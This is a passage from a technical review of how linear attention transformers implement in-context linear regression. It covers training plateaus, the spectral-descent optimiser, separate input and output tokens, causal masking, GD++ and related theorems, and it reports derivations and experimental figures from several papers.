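These results, too, assume that v and b start at zero. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) analyses separate keys and queries but restricts the start further, making both matrices small multiples of the identity. The principal directions stay fixed during training, and the layer learns only how strongly to scale each one. Because the start already has the right directions, this analysis gives little information about how a layer finds them. When Zhang, Singh and colleagues start from random weights, the alignment develops during the plateaus. Their derivation of this is approximate, and they support it with simulations.

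### Early stopping and low-dimensional keys

A layer whose training stops on a plateau contains a truncated preconditioner. After m drops, it is

A = Σ_{i ≤ m} (1/γ_i) e_i e_iᵀ

For long prompts, this is approximately principal component regression, which fits a linear model using only the m highest-variance directions. In the example, a layer whose training stops after the first drop has A = diag(0.816, 0). This gives the same predictor as the false minimum described earlier, but with different weights. With separate keys and queries and v = b = 0, the layer would learn the second direction if training continued.

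The key dimension R determines how many directions one head can add. Zhang, Singh and colleagues trained layers with eight input dimensions, nine heads and values of R from 1 to 8. With R = 1, the loss had plateaus at all eight intermediate stages. With R = 2, clear plateaus came only before the first, third, fifth and seventh directions, and with R = 4, only before the first and fifth. All R key-query pairs in a head share one value entry. Once this entry has grown, the gradients for the remaining pairs are larger, so the head learns its other directions with a short plateau or none. This explains why a single head with full-dimensional keys can show just one plateau.

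With enough heads, a low key dimension R affects only the course of training. If the number of heads times R is below d, it also limits the final weights, because the summed key-query product cannot have full rank. The best layer then keeps only the directions with the highest variance. For isotropic inputs, it cannot perform even plain gradient descent, which requires the product to be a multiple of the identity and so to have full rank. With n = d = 10 and one head with R = 5, the best layer leaves 76% of the squared error, compared with 52% for full-dimensional keys.

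Zhang, Singh and colleagues repeated the experiments with softmax attention. The loss again dropped abruptly once when keys and queries were merged, and several times when they were separate and one-dimensional, so the difference does not depend on removing the softmax.

### The choice of optimiser

The order in which heads learn also depends on the optimiser. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) studied a simplified version of Muon, an optimiser that has recently become popular for its speed. Muon keeps each update matrix's singular vectors but sets all its nonzero singular values to approximately 1, so it moves equally fast in strong and weak directions. The simplified version, spectral descent, sets these values to exactly 1 and omits momentum.

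Their analysis uses d heads with one-dimensional keys, and each head starts aligned with a different principal direction. Under gradient flow, the head for direction i needs a time proportional to 1/(λ_i²ε_i), where ε_i is its initial size. Under spectral descent in the limit of small steps, all heads grow together, and the preconditioner at time t is

A(t) = Σ_i min(t³, 1/γ_i) e_i e_iᵀ

Spectral descent has no plateaus, and its timing does not depend on the initial weights. It ends at Γ⁻¹, as gradient flow does, but the layer implements different algorithms during training. Until the first head reaches its final size, spectral descent gives A = t³ · I, which is plain gradient descent with a growing step size, even when the input variances are unequal. In the two-dimensional example, this phase ends at t ≈ 0.93, when the mean squared error is about 0.348, nearly the best that a plain step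 can achieve. The second head finishes at t ≈ 1.36. Gradient flow instead passes through diag(0.816, 0), with an error of 0.434. With the same data and architecture, a researcher who examined both layers halfway through training could therefore find plain gradient descent in one and principal component regression in the other.

The assumption of an aligned start matters more for spectral descent than for gradient flow. A small random key aligns by itself under gradient flow because it grows fastest along the highest-variance direction, whereas under spectral descent it grows equally along all directions. Dragutinović and colleagues leave a full analysis of spectral descent from unaligned starts to future work, but the heads still learned simultaneously in their simulations of it.

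Their theory doesn't cover the full Muon optimiser with momentum and finite steps. In experiments with two-layer linear networks, some singular values kept oscillating around their targets under spectral descent with finite steps, and adding momentum did not stop this. They oscillate because the method takes a step of fixed size even when the remaining gradient is mostly noise. If linear attention behaves the same way, a layer trained with finite steps of spectral descent would match Γ⁻¹ only up to an error set by the step size.

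## Why each token must hold an input together with its output

All the layers analysed so far received combined tokens, in which x_i and y_i share one vector. Language models usually receive an example's input and output in separate tokens, with a word in one and its translation in another. If a regression prompt is split this way, a single linear attention layer cannot perform even an approximate gradient step, whatever its weights.

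### The product that the gradient needs

A gradient step from zero requires the sum Σ y_i x_i, in which every output multiplies its own input. A linear attention layer uses its context only through sums of outer products e_i e_iᵀ, so it multiplies each context token by itself and never by another context token. For a combined token this is enough:

```
e_i e_iᵀ = | x_i x_iᵀ   y_i x_i |
           | y_i x_iᵀ   y_i²    |
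```

The top-right block is example i's contribution to the gradient. The key supplies x_i and the value supplies y_i, and they are paired correctly because they come from the same token. The order of the examples doesn't affect the sum, so *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025), which also uses combined tokens, omits position codes, the vectors that mark a token's place in the sequence.

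### One layer with separate tokens

Xing, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of In-Context Learning in Shallow Transformers with Unstructured Data*, study prompts in which inputs and outputs alternate:

```
E = | x_1  0    x_2  0    …  x_n  0    x_query |
    | 0    y_1  0    y_2  …  0    y_n  0       |
```

The outer product of (x_i, 0) with itself contains only x_i x_iᵀ, and that of (0, y_i) contains only y_i². The off-diagonal blocks of EEᵀ are therefore zero. Of the four terms in the layer's prediction, the two that are linear in w disappear, including the gradient step. What remains is

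vᵀ(S + x_query x_queryᵀ/n) B x_query + (c/n)(Σ y_i²)(bᵀx_query)

The outputs now enter only through the sum of their squares, so shuffling them among the inputs or reversing all their signs would not change the prediction.

Position codes make the layer sensitive to order but do not solve the problem. Suppose every token also contains a fixed code p_j for its position. The outer products then include terms such as y_i p_jᵀ, so the layer can treat the third output differently from the fifth. Its prediction has the form

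ŷ = F(x_1, …, x_n, x_query) + Σ y_i g_i(x_query) + (Σ y_i²) h(x_query)

where the weights and codes determine the functions F, g_i and h. No term contains both y_i and x_i. To see what such a prediction is worth, multiply each part by the correct answer wᵀx_query and average over prompts:

- F does not depend on w, so its average product with wᵀx_query is zero when w has mean zero.
- The product of y_i g_i(x_query) with the answer is linear in x_i, so its average is zero when the inputs have mean zero and are independent of each other and of w.
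- The term with y_i² gives a product that is cubic in w, which averages to zero when w is as likely as −w.

The prediction is therefore uncorrelated with the answer, and the expected squared error is E[(wᵀx_query)²] + E[ŷ²], which is smallest when the layer predicts zero. More attention heads would not help, because the layer sums their outputs and each is uncorrelated with the answer.

If the inputs had a nonzero mean μ, the average output in the prompt would approach wᵀμ, and a layer with position codes could use that average to estimate the component of w along μ. It would still have no information about the components of w orthogonal to μ.

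Xing and colleagues similarly prove that the error of one softmax layer without position codes stays bounded away from zero as the number of examples grows. In their explanation, the scores that compare x_i with the query multiply values of zero, while the scores that multiply y_i contain no information about x_i. Their proof also uses the sign symmetry. Long prompts generated by w and by −w lead to nearly the same prediction, and the best single prediction for both is close to zero.

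### A first layer that copies

When inputs and outputs are in separate tokens, a second layer can solve the problem if the first layer joins each input with its output. Proposition 3 of von Oswald and colleagues gives weights for the first layer. Each token consists of a content vector a_j, which holds either an input or an output and is padded with zeros, and a position code p_j. The codes are standard unit vectors, so the inner product of two different codes is zero.

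1. The key of token i is its own code, p_i.
2. The query vector of token j is the next position's code, p_(j+1), which a shift matrix produces from p_j.
3. The score is therefore 1 for the next token and 0 for all others.
4. The value of token j + 1 is its content minus p_j. Adding it to token j erases the old code and writes the neighbour's content in its place.

A token that held x_i and a code now holds x_i and y_i, as Proposition 1 requires. (The value matrix printed in the paper's appendix shifts the code the wrong way and has to use the transposed shift matrix.)

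The layer also joins each y_i to the next input, x_(i+1), which creates mismatched pairs. Von Oswald and colleagues suggest a second head that sets the tokens holding these pairs to zero. For text, they consider the extra pairs desirable, since any two neighbouring tokens can serve as an input and its target.

The proposition covers both linear and softmax attention, but softmax picks out a single token only if the scores are large. Ten pairs and a query make 21 tokens, so a score of 1 for the next token and 0 for the rest would give the next token only 12% of the attention. Multiplying the scores by ten raises this to 99.9%.

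Unit vectors also need one dimension per position, so longer prompts require longer token vectors. Xing and colleagues prove that when the examples greatly outnumber a token's dimensions, the codes overlap and the first softmax layer of their model mixes x_i with other inputs.

### Training two layers on separate tokens

Von Oswald and colleagues trained a two-layer attention-only model on tokens that alternated between inputs and outputs. Its loss fell to that of one gradient step, although two layers can perform at least two steps when each token holds both an input and its output. This would be expected if the first layer was used to copy each input and its output into one token. Training took about ten times as long as with combined tokens, and its speed varied greatly between random seeds.

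To see what the first layer was doing, the researchers measured how sensitive its output at token j was to each input token, using the norm of the partial derivative. Shortly before the loss dropped, the output became highly sensitive to the next token, while its sensitivity to the others stayed low. This timing supports the copying explanation. However, the derivative shows only that information arrives from the next token, not whether it has the form that the second layer's construction needs.

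The first layer had to use softmax because the researchers could not train the model with linear attention in both layers. Proposition 3 shows that linear attention is expressive enough, so the obstacle must lie in training. A plausible reason is that linear attention passes on nothing when its scores are zero, so a first layer with small initial weights passes almost nothing to the second. Softmax attention still passes on an average of all tokens when its scores are zero.

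Xing and colleagues fix the first layer's key-query matrix at zero and add a causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The token of y_i then receives an average of the inputs up to x_i. These averages differ from token to token, so a linear second layer can extract an estimate of w even without position codes. But the estimate's relative error shrinks only like √(d/log n), so halving it requires raising the number of examples to the fourth power, for instance from 30 to 810,000.

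Without the mask, all tokens receive the same average. The off-diagonal block of the second layer's outer products is then proportional to the average input times the average output, so the whole prompt reduces the error no more than a single pair would. By the formula for isotropic Gaussian inputs, a single pair leaves (d + 1)/(d + 2) of the squared error, or 86% in five dimensions, and adding examples to the prompt does not lower this fraction.

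In experiments with five-dimensional inputs and 30 input-output pairs, a two-layer model with a mask had an overall squared error of 0.48 without position codes and 0.19 with trainable ones. Always predicting zero would give an error of 1. A hand-designed code that is the same for x_i and y_i and orthogonal to the codes of other pairs gave 0.20, so most of the benefit of position codes can come from identifying which tokens belong together.

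*Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* reports the same kind of binding in deeper models that predict the next element of a sequence. After training, a linear probe could recover the previous token almost perfectly from the first layer's output. The probe's error rose quickly for tokens further back, except in tasks where the model needed several past observations to infer the hidden state. Because these models had a causal mask, they brought an input and its target into one token by copying from the previous token, whereas the unmasked model of von Oswald and colleagues did so by copying from the next one.

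### The query's zero slot

The zero in the query's output slot sets the starting prediction to zero, but it also makes the query token look like an example whose output is zero. In a single layer with v = 0, this is harmless even if the query serves as its own key.

When layers are stacked, a query that attends to itself would treat the contents of its last slot as a label and contaminate the prediction, as Ding, Levinboim and colleagues (2023) point out in *CausalLM Is Not Optimal for In-Context Learning*. After the first layer, the slot holds −w_1ᵀx_query, which the second layer would treat as the remaining error on an example with output zero.

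If the context tokens can also attend to the query, the stack runs gradient descent on n + 1 pairs, the last being (x_query, 0). With noiseless data, a small step size and many layers, its prediction approaches the least-squares prediction on all n + 1 pairs, (1 − h)wᵀx_query. Here h is the query's leverage, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly a point determines its own fitted value. The leverages of all the points add up to d, so h averages d/(n + 1). With d = 10, the extra pair multiplies the correct answer by 0.09 on average when n = 10 and by 0.90 when n = 100.

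Several later papers exclude the query for this or similar reasons. In *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (2025), only the labelled examples serve as keys. The mask in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) stops other tokens from attending to the final token.

### Causal masking

Models that generate text usually have a causal mask. The mask is necessary when every output in the prompt is also a prediction target during training. Xing and colleagues found that without it, a model with position codes copies y_i from the next token and reaches a training loss of almost zero, but fails on test prompts where y_i is missing. Von Oswald and colleagues avoid this problem by training the model to predict only the query's output.

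The mask does not affect the construction when it has only one layer, because the query comes last and can attend to every pair. In a stack of layers, the mask matters because it limits the updates of the context tokens. The first pair can attend only to itself, the second to itself and the first, and so on. Ding and colleagues show that each position j then has its own coefficient vector w_j, whereas an unmasked stack has one vector for the whole prompt.

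They also derive where these vectors end up after many layers. At the fixed point, every context token has an error of zero, so w_j fits example j exactly. Moreover, w_(j+1) can differ from w_j only by a multiple of x_(j+1), the one input that position j could not see. These two conditions give

w_(j+1) = w_j + (y_(j+1) − w_jᵀx_(j+1)) x_(j+1) / ‖x_(j+1)‖²

This is online gradient descent, which visits each example once, in order. Each step fits the newest example perfectly but may worsen the fit to earlier ones. The query receives w_n, which generally differs from the least-squares solution that the unmasked stack approaches.

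Ding and colleagues tested the hand-built weights on noiseless problems with 40 pairs and 16-dimensional inputs drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The query error kept falling from layer to layer with full attention among the examples, but stayed above 0.1 with the mask. The online formula predicts roughly this level. Each example removes on average 1/d of the squared error in w, which leaves a query error of (16/3)(15/16)^40 ≈ 0.40 after 40 examples. By the same formula, bringing the error below 0.01 takes about 98 examples, and the researchers needed more than 100.

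With noisy outputs, more examples would not bring the error to zero, because every step also fits the noise in the newest output. For isotropic Gaussian inputs and noise of variance σ², the excess error settles at σ²d/(d − 2), or 1.25σ² in ten dimensions, whereas with least squares it approaches zero as examples are added.

These calculations concern hand-built weights, and a trained model could use others. Ding and colleagues also trained 24-layer softmax transformers on linear regression. The masked models did worse there too, with an error of 0.19 against 0.0086 when all layers shared their weights, and 0.016 against 0.0025 when each layer had its own. The much smaller gap in the second case suggests that the models with separate weights were less restricted to this one iteration.

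*Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* also shows that stacking the one-step construction under a causal mask gives a biased algorithm, but it describes an alternative that can reach an accurate solution under the same mask. The attention layers first transform the current input x into an approximation of (XXᵀ + I/λ)⁻¹x, where X contains the earlier inputs and λ sets the strength of the regularization. One gradient step from zero, using the original inputs as keys, then gives the ridge regression prediction. Adding layers improves the approximation, and the layers compute it at all positions in parallel.

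### Bias matrices

Each term in the output of linear attention is a product of three token entries, two from a context token and one from the query. To compute a product of only two entries, or a constant, the layer needs a token entry that is always the same. *An extension of linear self-attention for in-context learning* (Hagiwara, 2025) instead adds a bias matrix to each of the three factors, which lets the layer output any constant matrix, reproduce its input, or multiply two or three blocks of the input.

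Hagiwara illustrates the difference with gradient descent for ridge regression, whose gradient XXᵀw − Xy + λw adds products with different numbers of factors. Ordinary linear attention can compute all three terms with three heads, but only if the input matrix already contains a 1, an identity block, and data scaled by the square roots of the step size and the penalty. With biases, the input matrix can hold the inputs, the outputs, the constants and the current w as separate blocks, but the computation then takes two successive attention blocks with four heads each.

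Hagiwara's outputs and inputs occupy different blocks, but this doesn't contradict the result for separate tokens because the weight matrices act across examples. They contain a row and a column for every example and match the i-th output to the i-th input by index. Even without biases, each matrix has 2n + d + 3 rows and columns, or 33 for n = d = 10, compared with 11 in the usual layer. Because the pairing is stored in the weights instead of the tokens, the weights fit only one prompt length.

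### Constant entries and division

A constant entry in every token has a similar effect to a bias and works at any prompt length. In a paper from July 2026, *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (Hagiwara, 2026), the tokens are (1, x_i, y_i), with a single input coordinate. The outer products now include the sums of the x_i and of the y_i, so the model can fit a line with an intercept. Its target is the least-squares prediction

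ŷ = ȳ + (C/V)(x_query − x̄)

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages in the prompt, V is the variance of the inputs and C is their covariance with the outputs.

Linear attention cannot divide by V, so the construction uses layer normalization, which subtracts a token's mean and divides by its standard deviation. The first of two layers uses the constant entry to compute the averages and subtracts them. The second computes V and C(x − x̄) in the same token, with weights that make V by far the largest entry. The standard deviation is then nearly proportional to V, so normalizing the token produces (C/V)(x − x̄). Subtracting the average also turns the query's zero slot into −ȳ, which supplies the intercept after a change of sign.

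In this construction, the query also counts as a key, which distorts the averages and requires a long prompt. A follow-up from November, *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (Hagiwara, 2026), masks the query out of the keys and values, so it doesn't need a long prompt.

Both papers describe training a two-layer, two-head model ten times on prompts with 50 pairs. The target was the least-squares prediction, and a penalty pushed unneeded weights towards zero. Hagiwara tested whether a trained model divides as the construction does by correlating 1/V with the reciprocal of the standard deviation in the second layer's normalization.

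| | Query also a key | Query masked |
|---|---|---|
| Median squared test error | 0.0010 | 0.0001 |
| Lowest test error | 0.00063 | 0.000058 |
| Correlation in the run with the lowest error | 0.51 | 0.97 |
| Runs with a correlation above 0.9 | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

The errors were about ten times lower with the mask, but the penalty also differed between the two experiments. Most runs in both experiments did not clearly use the division step, so the model must have other ways to approximate least squares.

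Hagiwara regressed the best masked run's output on ȳ, (C/V)x_query, (C/V)x̄ and several other terms. The first three coefficients were 1.000, 1.000 and −1.003, and the rest were close to zero. Any accurate model would give similar coefficients, whatever its method, so the correlation with 1/V is better evidence for the construction. Four gradient steps on the slope, with the best step size tried, reach nearly the same error (0.000061), so accuracy alone cannot distinguish the two methods either.

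## Trained weights in models with several layers

Weight entries that have no effect in a single-layer model can matter in a model with several layers, because later layers take the whole token as input. Trained multi-layer models use some of these entries, which lets them do better than repeated gradient steps.

### Several gradient steps

One can stack the hand-built layer without changing it. After the first layer, every context token holds the residual y_j − w_1ᵀx_j in place of its target, and the query slot holds −w_1ᵀx_query. The second layer repeats the same arithmetic on the residuals, which gives the gradient at w_1 instead of at zero. For L layers with preconditioners A_1, …, A_L, the remaining error in the coefficient vector is

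w − w_L = (I − A_LᵀS) ⋯ (I − A_1ᵀS) w

If every A_k is a multiple η_k of the identity, the product is a polynomial of degree L in S. Its roots are the values 1/η_k, and its value at zero is always 1. For large isotropic problems, the distribution of S's eigenvalues is known (the Marchenko–Pastur law), and the best polynomial follows from it. It leaves a fraction

1 / (1 + n/d + (n/d)² + … + (n/d)^L)

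of the squared error. With as many pairs as dimensions, this is 1/(L + 1), or one half after one step, a third after two and a sixth after five.

Von Oswald and colleagues found that trained stacks generally have a lower loss than the same number of plain gradient steps.

### GD++

They explain the difference by a variant of gradient descent that they call GD++. It adds one block to the hand-built weights. For W_0 = 0, and with their convention that the layer does not divide by n, the merged matrices are

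```
W_KQ = | I  0 |        W_PV = | −γI    0   |
       | 0  0 |               |  0   −η/n  |
```

The bottom-right entry of W_PV performs the gradient step on the targets, as before. At the same time, the new block changes every input, including the query's:

x_j ← (I − γXXᵀ) x_j

where X has the n context inputs as its columns, so XXᵀ = nS. In the last layer this change has no effect, because nothing reads the inputs afterwards.

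The first layer of a GD++ stack multiplies each input by H = I − γXXᵀ. The second layer takes inner products of these transformed inputs, so its scores are x_iᵀH²x_j. In the original coordinates, this is a gradient step with preconditioner H². This preconditioner depends on the prompt, because the first layer computes it from the prompt's inputs, whereas a single layer's preconditioner is the same for every prompt.

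The polynomial also has a much higher degree. The transformation turns an eigenvalue λ of XXᵀ into

λ(1 − γλ)²

so each layer triples the degree of the eigenvalues that the next layer works with. Two layers of GD++ give an error polynomial of degree 4, and five layers give degree 121, compared with 2 and 5 for plain steps. With suitable coefficients in each layer, the number of layers needed for a given accuracy grows as slowly as it does for Newton's method, which is a rival description of what deep models do.

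The map leaves small eigenvalues λ almost unchanged. It reaches its maximum at λ = 1/(3γ) and returns to zero at λ = 1/γ, so it reduces large ones. This lowers the condition number, the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue. Gradient descent is slow when this ratio is high, because the largest eigenvalue limits the step size, and the error in the direction of the smallest one's eigenvector then barely shrinks at each step.

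Von Oswald and colleagues read γ from the weights of trained two-layer recurrent models, which apply one layer twice. They also recorded the smallest and largest eigenvalues of XXᵀ over 10,000 tasks. Putting these ranges through the map gives:

| Pairs n | Trained γ | Eigenvalues before | Eigenvalues after | Ratio before | Ratio after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.179 | 0 to 4.6 | 0 to 0.83 | – | – |
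| 25 | 0.099 | 0.097 to 7.7 | 0.095 to 1.5 | 80 | 16 |
| 50 | 0.056 | 0.67 to 10.8 | 0.62 to 2.6 | 16 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 0.029 | 2.9 to 17.2 | 2.4 to 5.1 | 6.0 | 2.1 |

The researchers suggest that training tunes γ to improve the conditioning. The values of γ that minimise the condition number over these extreme eigenvalues are slightly larger than the trained ones, a gap they attribute to the simplicity of the argument.

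A more direct explanation is that training minimises the average error after exactly two steps. With the same η and γ in both steps, that error depends on the polynomial

(1 − ηλ)(1 − ηλ(1 − γλ)²)

where η now multiplies the sum of the errors, without the factor 1/n. Averaging its square over the Marchenko–Pastur law and minimising over η and γ gives γ ≈ 0.18 for ten pairs and γ ≈ 0.098 for 25, almost exactly the trained values. (This assumes inputs between −½ and ½, which fit the recorded eigenvalues as well as the single-layer losses.) The two steps then leave about 26% of the squared error with ten pairs and 4% with 25. Two plain steps with a shared step size leave at best 37.5% and 14%.

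### Recurrent models match GD++ entry by entry

A recurrent model has only one pair of merged matrices, so the comparison is as simple as for a single layer. After the same scale correction, the key-query product of a trained three-layer recurrent model is close to the identity with a zero in the last corner. The projection-value product is diagonal, with ten nearly equal entries for the input transformation and a different last entry for the step size. Averaging the trained and constructed weights also gives the same loss.

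This is stronger evidence than the picture of a single layer because all 242 entries can affect the prediction when the model applies the layer more than once. The construction leaves only η, γ and the free scale to fit.

Early in training, the models' predictions aligned well with plain gradient descent. Later this alignment weakened, while the alignment with GD++ became almost perfect. A recurrent model with ten repetitions gave similar results, although its final loss was higher than that of a five-layer model with separate weights.

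### Layers with separate weights

For the five-layer model, von Oswald and colleagues tuned a separate η and γ for each layer, ten numbers in total. GD++ then matched the model's predictions almost perfectly, and both had a loss close to zero. By the formula above, five steps of plain gradient descent would still leave about a sixth of the squared error with ten example pairs in ten dimensions. On inputs far from the training range, the match was worse than for recurrent models.

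The evidence from the weights is weaker. After the simple scale correction, interpolating between the trained and constructed weights worked only for some random seeds. The researchers attribute this to the scalings in different layers affecting each other, and leave a better correction to future work.

The input transformation is one source of this ambiguity. For a long prompt with isotropic inputs, XXᵀ is close to a multiple m of the identity, so the transformation multiplies every input by roughly 1 − γm. The next layer can compensate by dividing its step size by (1 − γm)², so many combinations of γ and later step sizes give nearly the same predictions.

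The interpolation test can also fail because of the order of the steps. In the large isotropic problem with n = d, the best two plain steps have sizes 1 and ⅓, and they leave a third of the squared error in either order. If the trained model uses one order and the construction uses the other, they make identical predictions, but averaging their weights gives two steps of size ⅔. Those steps leave 51% of the squared error, slightly more than a single optimal step, and no rescaling of the layers would fix this.

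A failed interpolation is therefore not evidence that a deep model departs from GD++. But nobody has shown that these models' weights match the hand-built GD++ weights entry by entry, so the evidence that they implement GD++ comes mainly from their predictions.

### What theory establishes about the optimum

Ahn and colleagues analyse the loss of deeper models in three theorems. Each restricts the weights in advance. Theorems 2 and 3 use the sparse form

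```
W_PV = | 0  0 |        W_KQ = | −A_k  0 |
       | 0  1 |               |  0    0 |
```

in every layer k, so the model can perform only preconditioned gradient steps, and the question is which preconditioners are best.

Theorem 2 covers a two-layer model with isotropic Gaussian inputs and task vectors, and symmetric A_1 and A_2. It shows that some pair of diagonal matrices minimises the loss. Diagonal matrices allow the step size to differ between the two steps and between coordinates within a step. The theorem does not prove that the best matrices are multiples of the identity, although the problem is symmetric across coordinates.

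Theorem 3 allows any number of layers and any input covariance Λ, with task vectors drawn from N(0, Λ⁻¹). As in the single-layer case, this is an isotropic problem in different units. The theorem proves that the set of weights in which every A_k is a multiple of Λ⁻¹ contains points where the gradient of the loss is arbitrarily small. The gradient is taken with respect to all entries of the A_k, so it includes directions that lead out of the set.

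The proof uses the symmetries of the prompt distribution to construct a path that stays inside the set and lowers the loss as fast as gradient flow would. The loss can't fall below zero, so the gradient must become arbitrarily small somewhere along the path, but it may not reach zero anywhere in the set. A point where it does reach zero could still be a saddle or a poor local minimum. Ahn and colleagues show that the loss can have several critical points.

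Theorem 4 adds a trainable d × d block B_k in the top-left corner of W_PV, which lets each layer transform the inputs. As before, the loss gradient becomes arbitrarily small on the set where every A_k is a multiple of Λ⁻¹ and every B_k is a multiple of the identity. For isotropic inputs, these weights implement GD++.

Neither Theorem 3 nor Theorem 4 proves that these weights are globally optimal or that training reaches them. Ahn and colleagues support both claims with experiments.

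### Three-layer experiments within the sparse form

The experiments used three layers and five-dimensional inputs. The covariance had eigenvalues 1, 1, 1, ¼ and 1/16, with a new random rotation for each of the five runs. Prompts had 20 pairs in the test of Theorem 3 and 10 in the test of Theorem 4.

If A_k is a multiple of Λ⁻¹, then Λ^(1/2) A_k Λ^(1/2) is a multiple of the identity. The researchers therefore tracked this product's distance from a scaled identity, using the measure Dist from their single-layer comparison, and found that it fell towards zero in all three layers. The distance of A_k itself from a scaled identity stayed high, as expected, since Dist(Λ⁻¹, I) is 0.78 for these eigenvalues. The trained models used a preconditioner close to the predicted one, so plain gradient descent does not describe them.

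In the test of Theorem 4, B_1 and B_2 also approached multiples of the identity. (The last layer's B has no effect.) The A_k grew from layer to layer, so the model took larger steps in later layers. Ahn and colleagues relate this to the transformed inputs being better conditioned. The transformation also shrinks the inputs, so the same progress requires a larger step.

They took the small final losses as a sign that the critical points might be global optima. This inference is weaker than it looks for the model with 20 pairs. By the formula for plain steps, the best scaled copies of Λ⁻¹ should still leave around 1% of the squared error, so either the best weights or slightly worse ones could produce a plot that falls almost to zero.

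The experiments also do not show whether training would make the other blocks zero. The three pairs of merged matrices have 216 entries, but the researchers trained only the 75 entries of the A_k for Theorem 3, or 125 entries with B_1 and B_2 for Theorem 4. They fixed the rest at the values in the theorems, so the zero blocks were an assumption. Von Oswald and colleagues, by contrast, trained all entries.

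### A rotation when layers share their weights

Sharing one A between layers changes the optimum. *Context Collapse* works out the case of two layers and two-dimensional isotropic inputs in the sparse form. With fewer than 15 pairs, the best A is a multiple of the identity. From 15 pairs on, it has the form

```
A = |  a  k |
    | −k  a |
```

with k ≠ 0. The entries k and −k form a skew-symmetric part, which rotates the gradient. The best multiple of the identity is then a saddle, so a point with zero gradient and the expected form can still fail to be optimal.

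The rotation helps, for example, when S has eigenvalues 1.2 and 0.8 and a = 1. A plain step overshoots along one direction and undershoots along the other, leaving errors of −0.2 and 0.2 times the original. A second identical step reduces both to 0.04. Separate weights could remove the error completely by using step sizes of 1/1.2 and 1/0.8. Shared weights can also do this with a rotation, because two steps then multiply the error by 0.04 − 0.96k², which is zero for k ≈ 0.204. The sign of k doesn't matter, so A and Aᵀ are equally good solutions.

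A fixed k suits only prompts with a similar spread of eigenvalues, and in short prompts the spread varies too much for the rotation to help. In simulations, *Context Collapse* finds the same transition in larger models, for example at ten pairs with five dimensions and six layers. According to a formula fitted to such simulations, the threshold for ten dimensions is about 76 pairs with two layers and 36 with three. Von Oswald and colleagues usually use ten pairs, well below both thresholds, so their heat maps do not test the prediction. Their layers could also transform the inputs, which the formula does not cover.

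### Prompts with different noise levels

GD++ does not use every kind of entry that the symmetries of the problem permit. Isotropic problems look the same after any rotation of the inputs and after a change of sign of all outputs. A layer that respects both symmetries has the form

```
W_PV = | p_x I   0  |        W_KQ = | q_x I   0  |
       |  0     p_y |               |  0     q_y |
```

GD++ is the special case q_y = 0. With a nonzero q_y, the scores also compare outputs with outputs.

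*Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* (Vladymyrov, Sandler and colleagues, 2024) studied a task where this extra entry is useful. Each prompt has its own noise level σ, which the model does not receive. A good predictor should shrink its coefficients more when the noise is high, as ridge regression does, so it has to estimate the noise from the pairs.

They trained models with one to seven layers on 20 pairs in ten dimensions and measured how far each model's loss exceeded that of ridge regression with the true σ. Some models had full matrices, some had the four-number form above, and some were limited to GD++.

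When σ was uniform between zero and a maximum, the full and four-number models performed about equally well. The GD++ models were no better than ridge regression with one fixed penalty for all prompts. With two layers, the full and four-number models behaved much like GD++. With four layers, they beat ridge regression with an estimated noise level when the maximum σ was 4 or more. With five or more layers, they matched or beat a version of that method with two more tuned parameters.

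The entry q_y produces two terms that GD++ lacks:

- The product p_y q_y multiplies every output, including the query's, by 1 + p_y q_y Σ y_i². If the product is negative, the layer shrinks its predictions more when the outputs in the prompt are large.
- The product p_x q_y adds a multiple of y_j Σ y_i x_i to each input x_j. When a gradient step follows, this changes the effective step size by a factor that depends on the least-squares residuals r_i, approximately 1 + p_x q_y Σ r_i². If the product is negative, noisier prompts get smaller steps.

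The rescaling works best after a gradient step, because the context tokens then hold residuals, whose sum of squares reflects the noise more than the signal. Vladymyrov and colleagues prove that, in the limit of long prompts, one layer of each kind is enough for two noise levels. For example, if σ is 1 or 3 and the inputs are scaled so that XXᵀ is close to the identity, ridge regression multiplies the coefficients by 1/(1 + σ²), which is 0.5 or 0.1. A gradient step of size 0.55, followed by a factor of 1 − 0.091σ², gives both numbers. For σ = 2, the same weights give 0.35 instead of the correct 0.2, so a continuous range of noise levels needs more layers.

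The second term also makes the updates resemble gradient descent with momentum, in which each step includes part of the previous ones. Vladymyrov and colleagues prove that, in general, every context input after a layer has the form Mx_j + y_j u. The vector u accumulates gradients and later affects the coefficient vector, whereas under GD++ it is always zero.

The weights of a four-layer full model, trained with noise level σ = 1 or 3, were mostly diagonal, possibly with a low-rank part. The model had a lower loss than the four-number model, but a higher loss on noise levels absent from training. The low-rank part may therefore do something specific to the two training levels, but the researchers do not identify what. Their analysis of the individual terms explains what such weights can do, but it relies on simplified layers with some terms switched off.

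### One layer applied through written steps

A single layer can also perform several steps if it writes down its intermediate results and reads them again, as a language model does in a chain of thought. Huang, Wang and Lee (2025), in *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought*, study such a layer. Its task is to output the vector w itself. The examples are tokens (x_i, y_i, 0, 0), and the current estimate is a token (0, 0, w_k, 1) at the end. The hand-built weights work as follows:

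1. The key-query product turns the estimate token into (w_k, −1, 0, 0).
2. Its score with example i is x_iᵀw_k − y_i, the current error on that example.
3. The projection-value product turns the example into (0, 0, −ηx_i, 0).
4. The layer averages these vectors, weighted by the errors, and adds the result to the estimate token, which gives w_(k+1).

The layer appends the new estimate to the sequence and starts again. Here the score contains the error and the value contains the input, the reverse of the construction by von Oswald and colleagues. Earlier estimates don't interfere because their first two slots and their scores are zero.

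Without written steps, the best such layer performs one gradient step of size n/(n + d + 1), as in the prediction task. The layer can recover w almost exactly if it uses a number of written steps proportional to log d and n exceeds d by a large enough logarithmic factor.

Huang and colleagues prove that gradient flow finds weights close to this construction. But they train the layer to reproduce the successive estimates of a gradient descent run with a fixed step size, and only the last target is the true w. The models above were trained only on the correct answers. The proof also assumes that every unneeded block starts at zero, that the entry multiplying y_i is fixed at −1, and that the two remaining blocks have the same eigenvectors.

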